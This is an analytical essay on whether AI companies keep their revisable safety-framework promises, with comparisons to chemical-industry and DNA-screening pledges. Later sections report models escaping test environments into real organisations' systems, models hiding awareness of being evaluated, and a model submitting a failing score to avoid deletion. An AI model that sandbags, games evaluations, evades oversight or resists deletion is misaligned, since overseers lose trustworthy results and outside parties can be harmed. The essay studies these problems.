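To show that a company broke a promise, critics must know what it promised and whether the promise was still in force. AI safety frameworks make both hard to establish. Some promises are so vague that nobody can tell whether the company kept them. Each company also writes its own framework and can change or withdraw a promise so that conduct once forbidden is no longer a breach. Clearer wording would fix the vagueness, but it would not stop a company from rewriting its promises.

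### A number and a phrase

Under the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted industry to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Suppose a company reported 200,000 pounds of these chemicals for 1988 and adopted the 50% target. It kept its promise if it reported no more than 100,000 pounds for 1995. Anyone could look up both figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

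A measurable target can still be easy to meet. Each company chose how much to pledge, and because the agency launched the programme in 1991 but measured cuts from 1988, companies got credit for cuts they had already made. But a company that fell short could not change the baseline year or the public register to improve its record.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. That phrase has no unit or baseline, and OpenAI's own leaders decide when the remaining risk is small enough. Two experts could study the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

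Other promises in safety frameworks have been precise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

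Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy updates page that it had missed some of these requirements. It had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

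The three-day delay was a trivial breach of the original promise. Under the new rule, even a three-month delay would not have been a breach. The lapse was easy to identify because the original promise was precise, but that precision did not stop Anthropic from relaxing the rule.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks published by late 2025, found that all of them include provisions for updating the framework, but only eight set conditions for halting the development of a model.

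### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to meet the requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, it called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

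A footnote in the policy also ruled out treating a catastrophic risk as acceptable because competitors' models already posed one. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

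Anthropic changed several supporting promises before it changed the main one. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. In March 2025 it withdrew that promise, calling it unnecessarily complex. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version then in force, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

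Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include strong evidence that a highly capable model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations, "But we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the US government had moved slowly on safety and put economic competition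 first. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that concluded that security capable of stopping the most skilled state attackers was "currently not possible".

According to the policy, there is also a risk that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

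Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz described outsiders who now thought no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In a follow-up post, he objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more sympathetic. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep written commitments it will not follow. A company that openly revises a promise at least warns outsiders, who might otherwise discover that the promise was empty when it mattered most. But people who acted on the old promise cannot always undo what they did.

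### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own promises partly dependent on what competitors do. Under its April 2025 framework, it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would make the world more dangerous and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

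To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has happened, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself makes the judgment about overall risk.

OpenAI's requirements stay in place unless it can show that a rival has been careless. Anthropic's 2026 policy reverses this burden of proof. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If a rival has or will soon have such a model and Anthropic doesn't know how careful that rival is, Anthropic has no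 duty to delay.

The word "every" matters. Suppose Anthropic has five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards. The probability that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic would then be free to proceed about two times out of three, even though each competitor probably had strong safeguards. With ten competitors, the probability that all do falls to about 11%.

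Google DeepMind introduced a similar condition in February 2025. In its first framework, from May 2024, it planned to pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. The second version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. Google DeepMind added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did so. The Future of Life Institute has asked the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

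Meta's 2025 framework was unusually direct in promising that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. But Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable one. The definition of danger can therefore make a promise depend on what rivals do, even without an explicit exception.

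The institute accuses Meta, among others, of moving the goalposts, but it also credits the company with describing risks in more detail and adding provisions on losing control of AI.

The choice of baseline can also prevent this problem. OpenAI measures how much its models could help a novice weapon-maker compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. With baselines like these, a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make a company's own model look safer.

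### Scoring the same decision twice

Suppose a company with Anthropic's policies has trained a highly capable model but does not yet have the safeguards to contain it. A competitor has a similar model with weak safeguards. The company decides to release its model anyway.

Under the 2023 policy, the company should have waited until the safeguards were ready. Under the 2026 policy, it can go ahead after publishing a report on the risks and explaining why the benefits justify them. If its argument relies heavily on the danger that rivals already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must first approve the report. The company may also need an outside review if it removes important information from the published version.

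The company has done everything it promised in its current policy but has failed to do the most important thing it promised in the original. This case is hypothetical, since Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and letting less careful developers move ahead.

Counting breaches can therefore hide a decline in adherence. Suppose ten companies promise to delay any model that fails a safety test, and each has one model that fails in each of two years:

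| What the company does | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the model, as it first promised | 8 | 4 |
| Releases it in breach of the promise | 2 | 0 |
| Revises the promise, then releases it | 0 | 6 |

Breaches fall from two to none, so a researcher who counted only breaches would report perfect behaviour in the second year. But the number of companies doing what they first promised has halved, which is compliance decay.

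The main studies of Responsible Care and Climate Challenge were less vulnerable to this error because they measured emissions. A chemical company's toxic releases do not fall when its trade association rewrites the code. Signers could sometimes escape a promise in other ways, such as leaving Climate Challenge, but leaving is easier to notice than a new footnote in a long policy. Wang and colleagues also avoided the error by scoring AI companies against the White House commitments, which no company could edit on its own. Researchers who score each company against its own safety framework can still make the error, because the company can rewrite that framework.

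Scoring a company against the original text has a drawback too, because improving a bad rule can count as breaking it. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its policy with what it considered a stronger test of whether a model could act by itself. A strict scorer would mark that as a failure. Researchers could avoid both errors by recording adherence to both the original and current promises and listing every revision separately.

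A revision also doesn't prove that the company will behave worse. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

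Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to agree to pause, so its conduct was closer to the 2023 promise than its current policy requires. But the 2023 promise covered training as well as release, and set out what the company had to achieve before it could resume. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page two days after the announcement, but the current version was still the one from July, which allows a pause but does not require this one. Anthropic can therefore end the pause when it likes without breaching its framework.

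### Were the early promises based on poor knowledge?

Companies defend their revisions by arguing that they wrote the first promises before anybody understood the risks well. A responsible company should correct a rule based on a mistake, because such a rule can waste effort or even cause harm. Anthropic was open about its uncertainty. It compared its 2023 policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and expected to revise its safety levels as it learned more.

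This defence works well for the testing rules. Nobody in 2023 had much experience of measuring dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic could learn only by trying that a three-month schedule produced rushed tests. The ambiguous results on biological weapons are also new knowledge, and a good reason to change how the company decides whether a model is dangerous.

Ambiguous results are a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause. Under its older policies, Anthropic responded to them by applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. The difficulty of providing safeguards for the highest levels is a weaker reason still. Anthropic may have learned that this difficulty was more likely than it had thought, but it had promised to pause in exactly that situation.

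Anthropic had also expected competition, as the 2023 footnote and emergency clause show, but it seems to have misjudged how governments would respond. It had hoped that by the time AI became very dangerous, the world would recognise the danger and governments would help coordinate safeguards. When this did not happen, a pause became more harmful to Anthropic and perhaps less useful to everyone else. This taught Anthropic something about politics and competition, but it did not show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

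Anthropic could still be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. If so, breaking the spirit of the original promise might be the better choice, but it would not count as keeping the promise. Outsiders have reason to distrust the argument against pausing alone, because any leading company can make it.

### Signs of learning and signs of retreat

Outsiders can look at when a company revised a promise, whether the new rule was stricter, how much notice the company gave, what reasons it published and who had to approve the change, but they can't observe its motives.

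It is suspicious when a company loosens a rule shortly before the rule would constrain a new model. A company that revises its rules only because it has learned more should find some too lax as well as some too strict. Its reasons for a change are more convincing when they refer to evidence that outsiders can check. Advance notice lets critics object before the change takes effect, and an independent body with a veto could stop a revision that merely suits the company.

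| Revision | Timing | Direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: six months between tests | After a test finished three days late | Looser | The old schedule led to rushed work |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: adoption may depend on rivals | Days before the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks | Looser | Some safeguards do little unless everyone adopts them |
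| OpenAI, April 2025: weaker safeguards if a rival is careless | A day before it released its o3 model | Looser, with conditions | A rival's release would limit the value of OpenAI's safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025: no protection required against sophisticated insiders | Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
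| Anthropic, February 2026: no unilateral promise to pause | Before it had to pause, by its own account | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Pausing alone could leave careless rivals in the lead |

The date of a revision proves little by itself, because leading companies release models so often that almost any revision falls close to a launch. A better test is whether the old rule would have constrained the new model. OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach a High threshold, so its new clause about rivals made no difference to that release. But Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its third-level security standard, and the company had just made that standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic's explanation for the change may be correct, but the company presumably understood the threat from insiders before that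 week.

The October 2024 change looks most like learning. Anthropic disclosed its lapses and gave a practical reason for the change. It had missed the deadline by only days but lengthened the interval by months, so it had little need of the change to excuse the lapse. The February 2026 revision is harder to classify. Anthropic published its reasons at length and acted before it had to choose between pausing and competing. But two weeks earlier it had warned that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the most important change removed a limit on what the company could do.

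Anthropic has also tightened some rules. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for advanced weapons in March 2025. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of them and approve the reviewers. Most of the additions since the start of 2026 concern reporting and oversight, but the biggest removal was to the rules on when the company must stop. More transparency may help outsiders judge a risky decision, but it does not by itself prevent the company from making one.

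None of the revisions does well on notice or outside approval. Anthropic and OpenAI published the changes in the table on the day they took effect. Anthropic's rules allow this, and require its board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trust's power to appoint directors gives the process some independence from management, but nobody outside the company's structure can veto a change. A company could make its promises more credible by announcing any weaker rule several months ahead and keeping the old rule for models already in training.

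A company can also change a promise by clarifying a vague term. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. It narrowed the definition again in July. According to the policy's list of changes, a model would not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

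Suppose the field used to advance by 100 units a year but would now advance by only 40 without AI tools, because good ideas have become harder to find. If the tools bring progress back up to 100, they have made research two and a half times as fast, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that this trend might continue and that it wants to detect a dramatic acceleration, which is a reasonable purpose. But someone who read the February text differently might have expected stronger safeguards, and could not have shown that Anthropic breached its pledge.

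OpenAI faced the same difficulty, but because it had left an important rule unwritten. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to "Critical" capabilities, the highest level. The framework required safeguards during development that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but did not define them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

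On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

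The timing looks bad because OpenAI was rewriting its rules just as a model first reached the level at which they mattered most. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also described tighter security for its research systems and closer monitoring of its models. The vague wording makes it hard to say whether these measures exceeded the old promise or only fulfilled it.

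Anthropic's newer safety goals show that a company can make a precise promise that isn't binding. The company calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this work on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. The page preserves the original wording and deadline, so readers can compare the result with the original goal, but they depend on Anthropic's own account of the comparison.

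## How can adherence be judged when the feared disaster has not happened?

A company could make a precise promise, never reword it and keep it fully without making anyone safer. To find out whether a promise works, researchers need an outcome measure, which records the harm itself, such as tonnes of pollution. A process measure records only the steps meant to prevent the harm, such as the number of tests a company ran. Researchers could judge Responsible Care by an outcome because US factories reported their toxic releases every year. The most important AI pledges concern catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check whether companies that keep their promises cause fewer.

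### How much does a quiet record prove?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that six AI companies sign a pledge and three years pass without a catastrophe. That makes 18 company-years. When an event has not happened in n observations, statisticians use an approximation called the rule of three. It puts the highest plausible risk, at 95% confidence, at 3/n:

highest plausible annual risk = 3/18 ≈ 17% per company

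(An exact calculation gives 15%.) Three years without a disaster would rule out a risk of one in five but would be consistent with a risk of one in ten or one in a million.

Measuring an improvement is harder still. Suppose the pledge halves each company's annual risk, from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need this many company-years with the pledge, and as many without it:

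n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Six companies would need nearly 800 years to provide enough data for just one of the two groups. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study of chemical accidents had almost 24,000 plant-years of data, and its results were still only weakly significant.

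A few years without a catastrophe should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a pledge works. If each of six companies has a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, there is an 83% chance that none will occur in three years. If the pledge has halved the risk, the chance is 91%. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the pledge halved the risk or did nothing should, after three years without a catastrophe, be only 52% confident that it halved the risk.

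These calculations assume that the risk stays constant and that each company's risk is independent of the others'. Neither assumption suits AI, because a new model may be dangerous in ways its predecessor was not, and several companies use the same outside testers, so one tester's mistake can affect them all.

### Counting tests and reports

Without an outcome to measure, outsiders usually count what companies do. They can ask how many tests a company ran, whether it published the results and whether it has a safety committee. These counts are useful for judging adherence when a company promised exactly those things, but a weak test counts the same as a strong one.

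Suppose two companies promise to test every model, and both do. One company's test catches 90% of dangerous models and the other's catches 30%. Both companies would score 100% for adherence, but if each built ten dangerous models, the first would miss one and the second would miss seven.

Outsiders could tell the two companies apart only by running the tests on models already known to be dangerous, and no such models exist for the worst dangers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA had a similar problem, but researchers found a way to test their safeguards directly.

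### Gene synthesis screening

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Because a few sequences could help someone recreate a dangerous virus, suppliers have long had a voluntary code for screening orders. No publicly known attack has used DNA bought this way, so nobody can judge the code by comparing the number of attacks before and after it.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the code developed. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a small fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as safe as possible, for delivery to a London house. In 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match,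 check the customer and keep records for eight years. The US government published similar voluntary guidance in 2010.

By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A supplier had to demonstrate its screening before joining but never had to pass a test again.

For years, DNA suppliers appeared to follow the government's screening guidance. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found widespread compliance. But Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, pointed out that it was hard to say when a supplier's screening was "good enough", because suppliers kept the details of their systems private and the guidance did not specify how many dangerous orders a system should catch. Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 suppliers and found that the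 sensitivity of their screening varied.

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested whether the safeguards would stop a suspicious buyer. With law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus or the toxin ricin from 38 suppliers, naming a buyer with no record of research in molecular biology. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the DNA, and only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. Some weeks later, after law enforcement was due to discuss the results with the suppliers, the researchers ordered again from eight American companies outside the consortium. All eight shipped without verifying the buyer's identity.

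The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened them correctly. Several members told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because each item was legal and harmless by itself. The test could not distinguish a supplier that missed the danger from one that noticed it and shipped anyway. Esvelt founded an organisation that offers a free screening system, so he has a stake in the argument for better screening.

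Both sides could be right, because a supplier could follow every step of the consortium's protocol and still sell DNA that a stricter protocol would have withheld. The 2015 report described whether suppliers followed the guidance, while the later test examined whether they would stop a dangerous order, so the contrast between them is not evidence that compliance declined.

Suppliers also had a commercial reason not to go further. Several told the researchers that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they held up orders for extra checks. The law rarely offset that pressure. In most countries, the main means of enforcement is export control, which penalises a supplier only for shipping dangerous sequences abroad without a licence (Beal and Alexanian, 2025, *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*).

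People who work on DNA security now set separate goals for process and performance. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want companies and governments to disclose little enough that a criminal could not easily work out which suppliers are careless. That goal limits how far the public can judge adherence, because a published ranking of suppliers would also show criminals which ones are weakest. AI companies can make the same argument for disclosing little about how they protect their models.

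In November 2026 the US government adopted a policy under which its standards agency, NIST, will test DNA suppliers and their screening software instead of relying on the suppliers' own declarations. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticises the policy for covering only buyers with federal research money.

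### Do more incident reports mean worse safety?

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could provide an outcome measure sooner. AI companies disclosed several in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models had gained access to the systems of real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), Meta disclosed a similar case the following week. The testing company Irregular was involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's cases.

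A run of disclosures like this could mean that AI was becoming less safe or that companies were getting better at noticing and admitting problems. The number of reports depends on all of these things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a company has 20 incidents in one year, detects 10% of them and discloses all it detects. It reports two. The next year it has 10 incidents but detects 60%, so it reports six. Its reports have tripled although its incidents have halved.

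Better detection explains at least part of the increase in 2026. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company noticed it only when it went looking in July. Anthropic had managed to reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The danger may have grown as well, since more capable models can presumably break into more systems. Nobody searched earlier years as thoroughly, so the disclosures don't reveal how much each factor contributed.

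Even the number of incidents depends on how people count. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in a July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI attributed all 19 to a few connected behaviours, according to Nolan. A researcher could reasonably record this as 19 incidents, ten or one.

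The incident rate is no more reliable. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. A larger search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The two rates measure different things, because the first review covered only runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. The apparent fall by a factor of about 2,500 therefore doesn't show that incidents became less common.

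A company can also change how it describes the same event. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. In September it reassessed them and called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. Someone counting only alignment failures would have recorded none in July and several in September.

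Reported incidents could fall while safety got worse if AI models learned to conceal their actions. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current models are still fairly bad at this, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. A company could also lower its count by searching less, so critics who treat every disclosure as proof of carelessness give companies a reason not to look.

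Even a perfect count of near misses would be hard to interpret. If one near miss in a thousand led to a catastrophe, a hundred a year would imply an annual risk of about 10%, but if the proportion were one in a million, the risk would be 0.01%. Nobody knows the proportion for AI, because there has been no catastrophe from which to estimate it.

### What happens after outsiders find a problem?

Outside evaluators can judge a company's safeguards without waiting for an accident, but their findings protect people only if somebody acts on them. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined how companies responded to 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose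 a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

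The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, since a company could fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. But the study shows that outsiders usually cannot confirm that an evaluation changed anything. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, returned to each nuclear plant about every two years. The September 2026 accord calls for the companies' boards to see that problems get fixed, so a later study could test whether documented responses become more common.

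Evaluators also depend on companies for access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. If companies submit only the models they are confident about, the published results will make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

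### When a model suspects a test

An AI model can behave differently because it is being tested. When an inspector measures a chemical plant's emissions, the managers might change their behaviour, but the plant itself does not respond to the inspection. If a model detects a test, it may act more carefully than it would in ordinary use, and the result will then make it look safer than it is.

Models now suspect tests very often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Suspicion can also be hard to see. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor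 had identified them 72% of the time and disclosed it in 11%. Anyone who relied on what the models disclosed would have thought that the problem was shrinking. (The figures for Opus and Mythos come from different measures, so the gap between 80% and 96% is not a trend.)

Suspicion matters because it affects behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers induced it. An invented example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it believes are real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects half of all tests, evaluators will measure:

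0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

If a later version suspects 96% of tests but is otherwise identical, they will measure:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

The model appears to have become four times safer, although its behaviour in real tasks has not changed. Its developer could in good faith report this as progress.

Tests of dangerous abilities can fail for the same reason. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. A company whose model hid its abilities could follow its safety framework exactly and still release the model without the safeguards it needed.

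Believing that a situation is a test does not always make a model more careful. In Anthropic's incidents, models attacked real systems partly because they believed the systems were part of an exercise. That belief does not fully explain the attacks, because when Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

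Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. AISI built a test environment that resembles a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often than in the standard version. But realism can also create risks. AISI had given its models internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, which made its July incident possible.

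### How invisible results affect what companies do

On balance, the absence of a measurable outcome makes companies less likely to keep the expensive parts of a safety pledge, because managers can easily underestimate the benefit of preventing a disaster. Suppose a precaution costs 30 a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a disaster that would cost the company 5,000. The precaution is worth 50 a year, so the company should keep it. A manager who thinks the chance is only 0.1% will value it at 5 and want to drop it. If the company did drop it, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster, in which case the manager would seem to have been right.

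A breach is also less likely to be discovered. A chemical company that neglected its pollution controls would normally have had to report higher emissions. When an AI company runs a weak test, it causes no immediate harm, and outsiders may see only that the model passed.

Companies can more easily keep the parts of a pledge that are visible and inexpensive, such as publishing a report, forming a committee or hiring an auditor, all of which cost less than delaying a model. If critics reward steps they can count, a company with limited staff has good reason to assign people to those steps, even when a harder and less visible test would prevent more harm. The company can then follow almost all of the procedures it promised while nobody knows how much protection they provide.

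A near miss can create some of the same pressure as a disaster. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that a model had reached the internet. It then introduced automatic monitoring that blocks such attempts as they happen, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI paused its riskiest tests after its own incident. It resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's faulty tests had been running since at least April, but nobody there knew that anything needed fixing until July.

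## What does rapid progress in AI do to promises made earlier?

A company that writes a safety framework has to guess what its future models will be like. If AI improves quickly, the framework's rules may stop fitting the technology. The company also has more to lose by waiting, because rivals get further ahead during a delay of the same length. A model may also reach a capability threshold before the company has built, or even defined, the safeguards it promised for that level.

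The chemical industry had less trouble with this. Responsible Care covered procedures such as emergency planning, which suited a plant in 2000 about as well as one in 1990. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore follow plants from 1988 to 2001 while the core of the code stayed much the same. In AI, Google DeepMind replaced its first framework after nine months, and OpenAI replaced its first after 16. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. A researcher collecting data once a year would observe each of these promises only once or twice before it changed.

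The older studies are a poor guide to how AI companies will treat a promise in its tenth year, since few of the promises are likely to last that long. Their findings on the first years of a code are more relevant.

### How fast is AI improving?

Some of the most recent evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

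The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), forum user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of two years' research at once. Catching up would lower loss sharply without permanently changing the pace of progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no corresponding break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use longer outputs, which pretraining loss does not measure.

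Other evidence suggests an earlier acceleration. METR also estimates the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. It originally found that this length doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* describes an update that put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from around the time models began to reason at length before answering. But it found no acceleration on a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

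Progress on benchmarks can also exaggerate what models do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google.

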